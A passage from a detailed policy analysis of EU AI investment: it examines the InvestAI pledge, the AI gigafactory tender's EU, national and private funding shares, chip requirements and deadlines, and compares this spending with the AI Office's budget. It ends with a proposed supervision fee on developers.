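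By April 2026 the gigafactory fund had raised no private capital and its structure was still unfinished, according to Warso and Keseru. They also found that neither the Commission nor the companies had published details of how the €150 billion would be distributed. In May, the OECD's AI policy database listed the initiative as active, but the entry, *InvestAI* (2026), has no figure for money raised.

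The best-documented large deal is the reported €1.3 billion that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, invested in Mistral in September 2025. ASML and Mistral both support the Champions, so the deal might count as money from "industry", in von der Leyen's words. It would count under the investors' own statement only if ASML is one of the 20 or so investors behind the pledge, and ASML is not among those they named. Either way, the deal is less than 1% of €150 billion.

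The increase in venture capital in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Warso suspects that much of it would have happened anyway, because American AI companies had become expensive and Europe has plenty of talent. This is plausible, but neither she nor the Commission can prove it either way, because nobody estimated in February 2025 how much investors would have spent without InvestAI.

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, recommended labelling AI money consistently across all programmes. This would have made the EU's part of the €200 billion easier to follow, but the Commission refused because of the cost and extra work. National governments backed the Commission that November. The Commission's monitoring project, AI Watch, last published investment estimates in 2022.

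Private databases only partly fill the gap. In May 2026 Crunchbase listed 8,036 AI companies founded in Europe since 2020, while Dealroom listed 13,361, mainly because the two define an AI company differently and cover different firms. Full access to such databases can cost up to €100,000 a year. For public investments made through the EIF, outsiders can find out which companies InvestEU money reached, but not the amounts.

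A count could be useful even with imperfect data. The public could follow three-quarters of the €200 billion if each investor behind the pledge published one figure a year for its AI investments in Europe, along with the share of that money it had raised before February 2025.

Two newer figures now stand alongside InvestAI's €200 billion. The Commission's 2026 package on technological sovereignty added another €100 billion target, according to Open Future's *From frameworks to factories*. On 13 November, von der Leyen said that Europe needed €500 billion for computing power, its own advanced models and related purposes, to come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget (onvista's *Von der Leyen* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) notes that this figure is an estimate of need rather than an adopted target. InvestAI's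 €200 billion was still a goal at that time.

### The argument over mobilisation targets

The European Commission argues that AI computing needs a lot of capital quickly, and that the EU cannot pay for it from programmes whose size it fixed years ago. The Commission therefore wants to "de-risk and crowd in" private investment for the gigafactories, alongside money from the EU, the EIB and national budgets. The Brussels think tank EPC (2025) made a broader case for this approach, arguing that the EU should concentrate its own spending on projects that benefit Europe as a whole and bring in more public and private financiers for the rest.

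A public target may also help investors to coordinate. A fund is more likely to pay for a data centre if it expects others to finance the power supply and the companies that will use it. Mobilisation has sometimes produced real commitments. The first phase of the Tech Champions Initiative attracted €3.85 billion from the EIB Group and six governments, with a known amount from each. All of that money was public, however, so it is weak evidence of how private investors will respond.

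In a document on the EU budget quoted by CSIS, the Commission admitted that "limited appetite for risk" hampers its ability to mobilise private investment through risk-sharing.

Some critics doubt that the EU can deliver. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, head of the London research firm Evident, told Communications of the ACM that InvestAI was "highly bureaucratic" and too slow. Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum looks like all promise* that the EU tends to meet its targets when it buys things itself or guarantees a market, and to miss them when it relies on private money. The AI factories fit the first half of that pattern, since EuroHPC has signed contracts for machines. The gigafactory fund still had no private capital in April 2026.

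Warso's main objection is that the investors attached conditions to their money and the Commission celebrated the pledge as a partnership. Usually it is governments that attach conditions, to the money they give companies. She draws on the researcher Leevi Saari, who calls this reversal an "inversion of conditionality". The danger is that the EU weakens its rules in return for investment that would have come anyway. The Digital Omnibus does not prove that this happened, because many companies and governments wanted simpler rules for their own reasons. But as long as nobody counts the investment, the EU cannot show that it got anything in return.

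## How much of the gigafactory money is the EU's?

EuroHPC has up to €1 billion of EU money for the AI gigafactories, or 3.3% of the €30 billion headline total. Another €4 billion could follow after 2027 if the next multiannual budget provides it. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution at both stages, and the Commission expects private investors to supply the other €20 billion or more. EuroHPC pays nothing until a site is running, so the first EU money will probably not reach a gigafactory before 2028.

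### From four sites to seven

In February 2025 the Commission planned a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, or €5 billion each. In December 2025 it signed an agreement with the European Investment Bank Group on supporting up to five gigafactories. The tender that EuroHPC opened on 30 July 2026 is for up to seven, and the headline total has grown to €30 billion, or about €4.3 billion each for seven.

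The 2025 total of €20 billion was to include both public and private money. In the 2026 plan, private investors alone are expected to contribute more than €20 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The other €10 billion is EU and national money, Agence Europe reports in *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

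The form of public support has changed too. In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU proposed grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment, with industry paying the rest and all running costs. Council Regulation 2026/150, in force since January 2026, kept almost the same total but split it between the EU, which may contribute up to 17%, and the participating states, which must at least match the EU's contribution. It also allowed public bodies to promise to buy computing time instead of helping to pay for the equipment.

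EuroHPC JU originally planned to let each bidder choose between the two, and hoped to open the tender as early as February 2026. The tender came out five months later and offered only the purchases, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out.

### Public bodies as customers

Under the tender, the consortium that wins a contract finances, builds and runs the site. EuroHPC and national governments are *anchor customers*. They promise in advance to buy computing time, which helps the consortium raise private capital. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out how the money then moves.

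EuroHPC first signs a framework contract with the consortium and a "specific contract" that fixes the first purchase. The consortium has up to 18 months to install its first chips and pass a technical audit. Regular payments start on the day the site is ready to operate and continue for five years, so the arrangement can last six and a half years. If the next EU budget provides more money, EuroHPC signs further specific contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

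The public buyers are paying for more than access to chips. At a medium-size site, half of their time goes to managed environments where researchers and developers can train and run their own models, and half goes to ready-made services, such as hosted models for public administrations and small companies. At a large site, the split is 60 to 40.

Purchases are safer for taxpayers than grants because the EU owes nothing if a site never opens, but they are worth less to investors, who have to wait for the money. For an investor who needs a return of 8% a year, €100 million in five equal yearly payments is worth about €80 million on opening day. EuroHPC had planned to increase the payments to cover this difference, but in the tender it set fixed ceilings.

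The purchases also make the €30 billion hard to interpret. Public payments will be income for the consortium and will arrive after it has built the site. If most of the €30 billion goes on construction and equipment, investors and banks will have to raise most of it upfront, and public customers will later cover up to a third. In that case, the €20 billion of private money understates how much the private sector must initially raise.

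Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thinks the gigafactories look more like a subsidy for private companies than a traditional EU-funded public resource. Whether they are a subsidy depends mostly on the price EuroHPC pays. It expects the discounts that large, long-term customers usually get, and will rank bids partly by price. If it gets those discounts, it is buying a service on ordinary terms, but anything it pays above the market rate to help a site get built is a subsidy.

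### The sums in the tender

EuroHPC has split the tender into two lots by size of site, and each site's funding into two phases.

| EU money | Medium-size sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Phase 1, per site | €100 million | €200 million | |
| Phase 1, total | €400 million | €600 million | €1 billion |
| Phase 2, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | |
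| Phase 2, total | Up to €1.6 billion | Up to €2.4 billion | Up to €4 billion |
| **Both phases** | **Up to €2 billion** | **Up to €3 billion** | **Up to €5 billion** |

With the national match and the private money, the headline breaks down as follows.

| Source | Amount | Share of €30 billion | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, phase 1 | €1 billion | 3.3% | Firm |
| Participating states, phase 1 | €1 billion | 3.3% | Firm only where governments have confirmed it |
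| EU, phase 2 | Up to €4 billion | 13.3% | Indicative |
| Participating states, phase 2 | Up to €4 billion | 13.3% | Indicative |
| Private investors | Over €20 billion | 66.7% | Hoped for |

The EU's firm commitment is €1 billion, or 5% of the €20 billion fund of 2025. Outside observers gave the same €1 billion figure on the day the tender opened, including Open Future in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) and Stan in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026).

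EuroHPC calls phase 1 "firm". The money is in the current EU budget, but EuroHPC has not yet signed the contracts or promised the money to any particular company.

The €4 billion for phase 2 is much less certain. It requires a new multiannual budget, a successor to EuroHPC and a separate financing decision, and each consortium must have met its phase 1 obligations. For a bidder planning a full-size site, four-fifths of the possible EU contribution is therefore not guaranteed.

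If governments use EU recovery money for part of their match, the EU's real share will be above 3.3%. But firm public funding will exceed €2 billion only if a government chooses to pay more than its match.

### Why the EU may never pay the full €5 billion

In both phases, the EU can contribute at most 17% of a site's IT CAPEX. IT CAPEX is the cost of the computing equipment, including chips, storage, networks, racks, the cooling the machines need and the first software licences. It excludes the building, general utilities, site preparation and running costs.

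A large site would therefore need about €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion of EU money (€1 billion ÷ 0.17). But EuroHPC puts the investment for a whole gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more, which appears to include running costs. Even if a site spent €5 billion on equipment alone, the EU could pay no more than €850 million. A medium-size site would need only €2.9 billion of equipment to receive its full €500 million, which looks achievable.

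The EU can pay €5 billion only if the seven sites together buy at least €29.4 billion of equipment, which would leave almost nothing of the headline €30 billion for buildings and power supply. If equipment made up three-quarters of the €30 billion, the EU could contribute at most about €3.8 billion. So either the sites will cost more than €30 billion, or the EU will pay less than €5 billion.

The estimates are imprecise enough to allow the first outcome. In the paper behind the 2026 regulation, the Council of the EU still used a figure of €3–5 billion per site. Consortia may also build beyond the minimum size, but the EU's maximum contribution stays the same if they do.

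The cap may also reduce the firm €1 billion, because in phase 1 the EU pays the fixed amount or 17% of the equipment cost, whichever is lower. To receive the full fixed amount, a medium-size site needs about €590 million of equipment and a large one needs about €1.2 billion. Whether the smallest permitted sites would reach those sums depends on how EuroHPC counts chips.

### How many chips does phase 1 require?

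A large gigafactory needs at least 40,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 100,000 after phase 2, which is the number of chips press reports usually give for a gigafactory. A medium-size site needs 25,000 in phase 1, barely more than Germany's JUPITER already has, and 75,000 after phase 2.

Together, seven sites would have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 600,000 at full size. The firm public money therefore supports a little over a third of the planned computing power. Every bid must include a binding plan for reaching full size, but EuroHPC allows the details of phase 2 to be vague because future chips and budgets are uncertain.

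The number of physical chips will be much lower than these figures. EuroHPC scores each type of chip on its memory bandwidth and its speed in seven number formats, then divides the result by the H100's score. The 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which are fast but imprecise, have 60% of the weight. This favours newer chips, since the H100 scores nothing for 4-bit work. With NVIDIA's published speeds, a GB200, the type of chip in Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI, scores about 3.4, but it does the work of only two to two and a half H100s when training a model.

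On that basis, 25,000 H100-equivalents are about 7,400 GB200s, and 100,000 are about 29,000 GB200s. When the Commission spoke in early 2025 of around 100,000 of the latest chips, it was comparing them with machines such as JUPITER, whose chips are from the same generation as the H100. The plan's size is still measured in H100-equivalents, although newer chips are more powerful.

Luxembourg is paying about €79,000 per GB200, which allows a rough test of the cap. At that price, equipment for the smallest permitted medium-size site would cost around €580 million, and 17% of that is just under €100 million. Equipment for the smallest large site would cost around €930 million, so the EU could pay about €158 million of its €200 million. If all seven consortia built only the minimum, the EU would owe a little under €0.9 billion in phase 1.

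That is an approximation. Bulk buyers should pay less per chip than Luxembourg does, which would lower the EU's contribution further. But bidders have good reasons to build more than the minimum, since EuroHPC scores larger sites higher and bidders can also claim the full amount for them. The €1 billion is best read as a maximum that EuroHPC may well come close to.

### What governments have pledged

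Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement with EuroHPC. According to Agence Europe, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are participating in the lot for medium-size sites, with eight other countries contributing. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are participating in the lot for large sites. If the participating countries are the possible hosts, ten countries are competing for seven places. Nine member states, including the Netherlands, have not signed.

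A government must pay what it pledged if EuroHPC selects a site on its territory. Otherwise the pledge lapses, though the government may still buy computing time at a site in another country. Adding up the national pledges would therefore overstate what governments will spend.

On the day the tender opened, France promised to order €100 million of computing capacity for its administration, researchers and hospitals. That equals the matching contribution for phase 1 of a medium-size site. The French government also said it would look for partners in other countries.

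Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at the port of Sines (The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026)). Spain and Portugal have committed €200 million for phase 1, and Spain has secured another €50 million for phase 2 (Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026)). The €200 million for phase 1 is probably per country, since it equals both Portugal's offer and the matching contribution for a large site.

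The two governments had still not agreed on the project in late October. They have a financial reason to agree, because EuroHPC treats a cross-border bid as one project and lets several states share the matching funding. In a joint bid, each would need to find only €100 million for phase 1. But the EU would also pay only once, up to €200 million for the whole project, whereas two winning bids could bring in €400 million.

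Spain's indicative pledge of €50 million shows how far phase 2 is from being funded. The EU could pay up to €800 million towards expanding a large site, but never more than the states do. If Spain contributed €50 million and no one else contributed, the EU could add at most €50 million. EuroHPC lets governments raise their indicative pledges over time, and few would promise hundreds of millions before knowing what the next EU budget contains. Still, phase 2 needs up to €4 billion from national parliaments, in addition to the EU's money.

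### Two new deadlines

In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids on both lots from 12 November 2026 to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that EuroHPC did so after receiving no bids. This is weak evidence of low interest, because the article appeared on 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, and companies rarely submit bids of this size early.

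On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium-size sites again, to 4 February 2027, and left the one for large sites at 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that all member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. For technical reasons, EuroHPC also discarded all draft and submitted bids for both lots and asked bidders to start again with new links.

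The second delay affects how certain the money is. EuroHPC JU told companies in June that national pledges would become binding six weeks before bids were due. If that rule still applies, governments in the medium-size lot have until about 24 December to confirm their pledges. Until they do, the €400 million of EU money for those four sites has no guaranteed national match, and EuroHPC cannot spend it without a match.

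EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027. That now looks difficult for the medium-size sites, since the evaluation cannot start before February.

### Who wants to build one?

In 2025 the European Commission informally asked for expressions of interest and received 77 non-binding proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. The number of serious bids will be much smaller, because a bidder now has to show how it will finance a site that costs billions.

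Spain's candidate for a large site brings together the telecoms company Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, the state technology investor SETT and the Catalan government. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the project as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. By 18 November, however, the authorities had approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the project at Móra la Nova in Catalonia, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026).

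Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton have teamed up for a Nordic-Baltic bid, Stan reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). Finland and Denmark are in the medium-size lot, with Sweden and the three Baltic states as contributors, so this group probably has until February.

The private money can come from outside the EU. Companies from the United States, Britain, Japan and many other countries may join a consortium, as long as an EU-controlled company leads it and the site is in a member state. Much of the equipment budget will go to American chip makers, whoever builds the sites.

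### Will there be enough customers?

Deutsche Telekom, one of the most obvious candidates to build a gigafactory in Germany, had not decided to invest by mid-November. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said he was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. He had expected public customers to fill 30–35% of a site, but he thinks that percentage applies only to the computing equipment, so in practice they would fill 10–15% at most. He said his investors could not finance a site on those terms.

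Höttges's complaint is consistent with the cap. The EU and the states together can pay up to 34% of the cost of the equipment, but the price of computing time also has to cover the building, electricity, staff and profit. The public share would fall to 10–15% if the full cost were 2.3 to 3.4 times the equipment cost. A multiple of 2.3 seems plausible over five years, but 3.4 looks pessimistic. Höttges is also a potential bidder who would gain from better terms.

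He added that operators must hold 60% of their capacity for public users, and that this would leave expensive equipment idle. The source of this figure is unclear. The tender does include a 60% figure for large sites, but it is the share of publicly purchased time that goes to managed development environments.

Telekom's own experience suggests that there is demand for smaller sites. It opened a computing centre in Munich in February 2026 for about €1 billion, and by November the site was sold out to customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck. Telekom is now doubling the number of chips there and raising the site's power to 20 megawatts. A large gigafactory must support at least 150 megawatts of computing equipment at full size, more than seven times as much. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs Telekom's IT services business, said that money, land and even electricity were available, and that the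 hard part was finding enough customers to pay the investment back.

EuroHPC has tried to deal with this by asking bidders for evidence of demand, such as letters of intent and signed contracts. It also lets bidders bring in hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as anchor customers. These companies could run their share of a site largely by their own rules, though EuroHPC still requires end users to be screened.

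Open Future sees a contradiction in the EU wanting gigafactories to make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies when those companies are among the few customers large enough to make a site profitable. Commercial data centres in Europe already lease much of their new capacity to them because such contracts bring a faster return. EuroHPC says hyperscalers should help mainly in the early years. Bidders must have a plan with deadlines for attracting a wider range of European users, and should have a European-controlled software system running within four years of opening.

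That answer depends on European demand growing quickly enough. If it does, early contracts with hyperscalers will help pay for capacity that European companies later use. If it doesn't, the EU may have helped finance data centres that the hyperscalers would have leased or built anyway. Public buyers would still receive the computing time they paid for, which limits the loss to taxpayers, but the firm public contracts cover only a small part of what a site needs to earn.

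## How do the sums compare on the same basis, now and after 2027?

The EU has committed about ten times as much per year to the AI gigafactories as the AI Office is estimated to cost. InvestAI's €200 billion is 10,000 times the Office's estimated yearly cost, but nearly all of that difference is money that the EU has not promised, that others would have to provide, or that will be spread over several years. The gap between the gigafactories and the Office could widen after 2027, because the next multiannual budget may add as much as €4 billion for the gigafactories. The Commission has not said how many people the Office will employ then.

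### The sums side by side

| | Headline | Firm EU money | Indicative EU money | National money | Private money | Years covered | Firm EU money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | | €17–29 million | €5–6 million a year for new posts | | | 1 | €17–29 million |
| AI Safety unit | | €7–11 million | | | | 1 | €7–11 million |
| AI factories | €2.6 billion | €486 million | About €800 million | About €1.3 billion | | 5 (assumed) | €97 million |
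| AI gigafactories | €30 billion | €1 billion | Up to €4 billion | Up to €5 billion | Over €20 billion | 5 | €200 million |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | | Up to €50 billion | | €150 billion | 5 (private pledge) | |

A blank cell means no figure is known. The rows overlap because the safety unit is part of the Office and the gigafactories are part of InvestAI, so adding the rows together would count some money twice. InvestAI's €50 billion is in the column for indicative EU money because the Commission announced it, but some of it may come from national governments or private investors.

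The €486 million for the AI factories is more certain than the €1 billion for the gigafactories, because EuroHPC has signed the contracts for it.

EuroHPC has not given a period for the AI factory contracts as a group, so the table uses five years to match the gigafactory payments. The €486 million would come to €162 million a year if it were spread over 2025–2027.

### From 10,000 to 10

The ratios below compare each sum with the AI Office's estimated cost for one year. The main figure uses the central estimate of €20 million, and the range uses the high estimate of €29 million and the low estimate of €17 million.

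| Sum compared with one year of the AI Office | Amount | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI, headline | €200 billion | 10,000 | 6,900–11,800 |
| InvestAI, the Commission's part | €50 billion | 2,500 | 1,700–2,900 |
| Gigafactories, headline | €30 billion | 1,500 | 1,000–1,800 |
| Gigafactories, all EU money | €5 billion | 250 | 170–290 |
| Gigafactories, firm EU money | €1 billion | 50 | 34–59 |
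| Gigafactories, firm EU money per year | €200 million | 10 | 7–12 |

Leaving out the national and private money for the gigafactories reduces the ratio the most, by a factor of six. Leaving out the indicative €4 billion divides it by five, and spreading the rest over five years divides it by five again.

The ratio also depends on which part of the Office is compared. The €200 million a year in firm funding for computing is 18 to 29 times the cost of the safety unit alone. It is 12 to 19 times the cost of the two enforcement units, which comes to roughly €10 million to €17 million a year at the Commission's rates, including 72 people and the safety contracts. Adding the AI factories raises the firm funding to almost €300 million a year, or 10 to 17 times the cost of the whole Office.

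In cash terms, the AI Office currently spends more than the gigafactories, because it pays salaries every month and the first gigafactory payments are unlikely before 2028.

### Is the comparison fair?

The ratio is a poor guide to how many people the Office needs, because computing equipment is expensive and the cost of supervision is mostly salaries. At Luxembourg's price, one GB200 chip and its share of the surrounding machine cost about as much as employing a contract agent for nine months, and the smallest permitted gigafactory would need thousands of these chips. A country also spends far more on building railways than on rail inspectors, which alone does not prove that it neglects safety.

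A regulator's needs depend on how many developers it supervises, how often they release models, and how much of their testing it has to check. A bigger budget for European data centres does not change how many models Google or OpenAI release. Christoph based his view that the Office is badly under-resourced on its mandate and the extra duties in the Digital Omnibus, so his argument does not depend on the EU's plans for gigafactories.

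Investment in gigafactories can also support safety. According to EuroHPC JU, the ready-made services that public buyers purchase from a gigafactory under the tender include safety guardrails and tools for auditing compliance with the AI Act. A public body will also monitor what kinds of users each site serves. These measures mainly protect users and the EU's security interests, so it is wrong to count the whole €1 billion as money spent against safety. They cannot replace the Office's work, because they do not test whether a new model is dangerous.

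The two are still worth comparing because Digital Europe helps pay for both the Office and the AI factories, so they compete for some of the same money. But the Commission wanted to move only €6.3 million from AI projects to extra staff for 2027, about half a percent of what Digital Europe spends in an average year, so this competition can hardly explain why the Office is small.

The comparison is better justified as a measure of priorities, because the money for both the Office and the gigafactories had to come from existing programmes. The EU found €1 billion for the gigafactories, or €200 million a year, while the Commission proposed €5 million to €6 million a year in extra spending for the Office's new duties. That ratio of more than 30 to 1 is a better indication of what the EU chose to expand than the Office's total cost.

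Even this has an innocent explanation, since a tenth of the money would be too little to build a gigafactory, while a few dozen extra staff are useful to the Office. The Office has also grown quickly in relative terms, from nothing to about 145 people in two years.

The ratio also doesn't reflect how the gigafactories could add to the Office's work. If they succeed, European companies will use them to train very large models, some of which may pose systemic risk, and the Office would have more developers to supervise. Neither the tender nor the Commission's staffing estimate for the Digital Omnibus includes money for that extra work.

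### What 100 more safety staff would cost

A hundred more contract agents would cost about €10 million a year at the Commission's average rate, and a hundred more officials would cost about €19 million. That is 5% to 9% of the firm gigafactory money for one year. Adding the roughly €27,000 per post that the Commission budgets for other administrative costs raises the share to between 6% and 11%.

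Staff costs for 100 contract agents over five years would be about €51 million. At Luxembourg's price, the same money would buy about 640 GB200s. The smallest permitted large gigafactory would need nearly 12,000 of them in its first phase.

These estimates assume that the Office could hire people at its usual pay. If it had to pay 100 people €1 million each, close to what leading companies pay some technical staff, they would cost €100 million a year, or half of the firm gigafactory money. The Commission's pay scales rule out such salaries. Even with the money available from the start, adding 100 people would take four years at the recent pace of about 25 a year.

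### The Commission's proposal for digital spending

After 2027 the Office and the gigafactories may depend on the same fund more than they do now. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed combining Digital Europe, InvestEU and several other programmes into a European Competitiveness Fund, which would have €234.3 billion for 2028–2034, in current prices.

Some reports give a much higher figure. Science|Business' *Council agreement on Competitiveness Fund would give EU governments a central role* puts the fund at €409 billion, or €362 billion after inflation. That total includes Horizon Europe, which the European Commission values at €175 billion and wants to keep as a separate but closely linked programme.

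The fund has four policy areas, which the Commission calls windows, and some money for activities that cut across them.

| Part of the proposed fund | 2028–2034 (€ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience, security, defence industry and space | 125.2 | 53% |
| Digital leadership | 51.5 | 22% |
| Clean transition and industrial decarbonisation | 26.2 | 11% |
| Health, biotech, agriculture and bioeconomy | 20.4 | 9% |
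| Cross-cutting activities | 11.0 | 5% |

The digital window would start at €5.8 billion in 2028 and reach €8.2 billion in 2034. The 2034 amount would roughly equal Digital Europe's budget for all of 2021–2027. The two are not fully comparable, because the new window would also pay for things other programmes fund today, such as digital connectivity.

Article 39 of the proposal allows the digital window to support AI factories and gigafactories, semiconductors, quantum technology, cybersecurity, 6G networks and digital identity, among other things. It also covers the "monitoring and enforcement" of relevant EU law. The Commission did not propose a minimum share for any of these, so the fund's work programmes and yearly budgets would determine the split later.

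The whole Office, at €20 million a year, would take about 0.3% of the digital window in 2028. If its enforcement units grew to the 160 people that Pour Demain recommends, the Office would cost about €29 million a year, or 0.5% of the window.

### Talks without a deal

National leaders have not agreed on the budget that would pay for the fund. António Costa, president of the European Council, presented a compromise on 21 November 2026, according to the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026). He proposed €1.58 trillion in 2025 prices, down from the Commission's €1.76 trillion (Público's *Costa propone recortar el presupuesto europeo para 2028-2034 hasta el 10%* (2026)). The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026) gives the cut as 10%, or €204 billion in current prices.

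Costa's plan would still raise spending on competitiveness by 120% compared with 2021–2027, and Horizon Europe would grow by 57%. Neither figure shows how much would go to the digital window. If the window were cut by 10%, like the whole budget, it would fall from €51.5 billion to about €46 billion, still several times what Digital Europe has now.

The leaders met later that week but did not reach a deal. Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026) reported that they will resume talks at their summit on 17 and 18 December. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported that an agreement by the end of the year was in serious doubt.

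The fund also needs its own law, which Parliament and the Council negotiate separately. The Council adopted a partial position in June 2026 but left the fund's size to the wider budget talks, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). That month DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for digital companies, expected Parliament to vote in October and negotiations between the institutions to begin late in the year. It also warned that Parliament's draft would give the fund and Horizon Europe separate work programmes and rules. This could complicate support for the AI factories, whose machines are now funded through Digital Europe and whose services are funded through Horizon Europe.

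If the EU has no new multiannual budget by 2028, the treaties extend the 2027 ceilings, so a delay would not stop all EU spending that year. But the ceilings only limit spending, and the new fund could not pay for anything until its own law was in force.

### What the €4 billion depends on

The second phase of the gigafactories needs a budget deal, a successor to EuroHPC and a separate financing decision. EuroHPC JU has not specified which programme would provide the €4 billion, and could award it only after 31 December 2027.

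A successor to EuroHPC may be hard to arrange. In its proposal for the fund, the Commission wants as few joint undertakings as possible, with shared administration. It does allow them for digital infrastructure, so a successor is likely, but the EU might merge EuroHPC's work into a broader body. That would take time, and the consortia need to know who their customer will be.

The Council's position would also give national governments more say over the money, since the Commission would need a formal opinion from member states before adopting the fund's work programmes. Nine member states have not joined the gigafactory purchasing agreement, and at most seven projects can win. Governments without a site may prefer to spend the money on chips, cybersecurity or networks.

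The amount itself looks affordable. At €4 billion, the second phase would take just under 8% of the digital window in the Commission's proposal, or almost 9% if the window shrank by a tenth. At its current cost, the AI Office would take less than 0.3% of the window over the same seven years.

If the full €4 billion arrived and EuroHPC also spread it over five years, EU money for the gigafactories would reach €1 billion a year while the two phases overlapped. The ratio to the Office's current cost would then rise from 10 to 50. If the Office had 160 supervisors, the ratio would be about 34. To keep it at 10, the Office would need €100 million a year, five times what it costs now. Nobody has asked for that, which is another reason not to use the ratio as a staffing target.

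### AI Office staff after 2027

The Commission has not published a separate staffing forecast for the AI Office after 2027. It estimates that the whole Competitiveness Fund will need 1,161 full-time posts every year until 2034. It already has staff for 986 of these, so 175 would be additional. It estimates that 923 of the posts will cost €164.9 million a year, or about €179,000 each.

These posts probably do not cover the Office's enforcement work. The Commission describes their tasks as coordinating the fund, carrying out its budget and advising projects, and does not mention supervising AI developers. There also seem to be too few posts to include that work. Only 168 are for external staff at headquarters paid from the fund's support budget, the kind of budget that now pays the Office's contract agents. If four-fifths of the Office's staff are external, as the original plan implied, it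 already has about 115 such people and would have more than 150 after the 2027 recruitment. If the 168 posts included them, almost none would be left for running the rest of the €234 billion fund.

The Commission has not yet specified the funding that the contract agents who join in 2027 will need. The proposed budget has a line for support spending, but the entry for each year is "pm", a placeholder without an amount. This is common in early EU budget proposals and does not mean that the Commission plans to cut the Office. An official plan includes an indicative amount of up to €4 billion for gigafactories, but there is no figure for the people who will supervise AI models after 2027.

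### Could developers pay for their own supervision?

A fee on AI developers would make the Office less dependent on these talks. The EU already has a model in Article 43 of the DSA, its law on online platforms. Very large platforms and search engines pay the Commission a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Each company's fee depends on how many users it has in the EU and cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

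The AI Act has no such fee for general-purpose models, so the Commission would have to propose one, and Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it. That need not take years, since Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus about seven months after the Commission proposed it.

The cost to developers would be small. Supervision by 160 contract agents, together with the current safety contracts, would cost about €19 million a year. Split equally among the eight large developers linked to the code of practice, that is €2.4 million each, which is less than 0.001% of Alphabet's turnover. It would matter more to a smaller company such as Mistral, so a fair fee would have to vary with size.

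Copying the DSA fee formula would not work well. It caps the fee according to net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Several AI developers have made large losses while building some of the most capable models. User numbers are also a weak measure of risk, because a model can reach people through other companies' products, or have few users and still be dangerous. A fee based on turnover, or on the computing power used to train a model, would fit the Office's work better.

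The method would also need a sound legal basis. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong type of legal act. The court did not object to the fee itself.

The usual objection to such fees is that a regulator may go easy on the companies that fund it. The DSA reduces that risk because companies cannot negotiate the fee or withhold it when they dislike a decision. A more practical objection is that most of the companies that would pay are American, so a fee could anger the US government, as the EU's fines have done.

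Costa's proposal could make it harder to win support for a separate fee. He wants to limit national contributions by creating five new sources of EU revenue, including one based on large companies' income from digital services. Some AI developers might pay that too, but the money would go into the general budget and not be reserved for supervision.

Fines would not solve the problem either. A single maximum fine on Alphabet, at more than €9 billion, would be enough to cover the Office's running costs for over 400 years, but this money also goes into the general budget. A regulator funded by fines would have an incentive to impose them, and would have no income in years when developers followed the rules.

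The main advantage of a fee is that it would protect the Office's staffing from the talks on the 2028–2034 EU budget, in which €20 million a year is too small for any national leader to defend.
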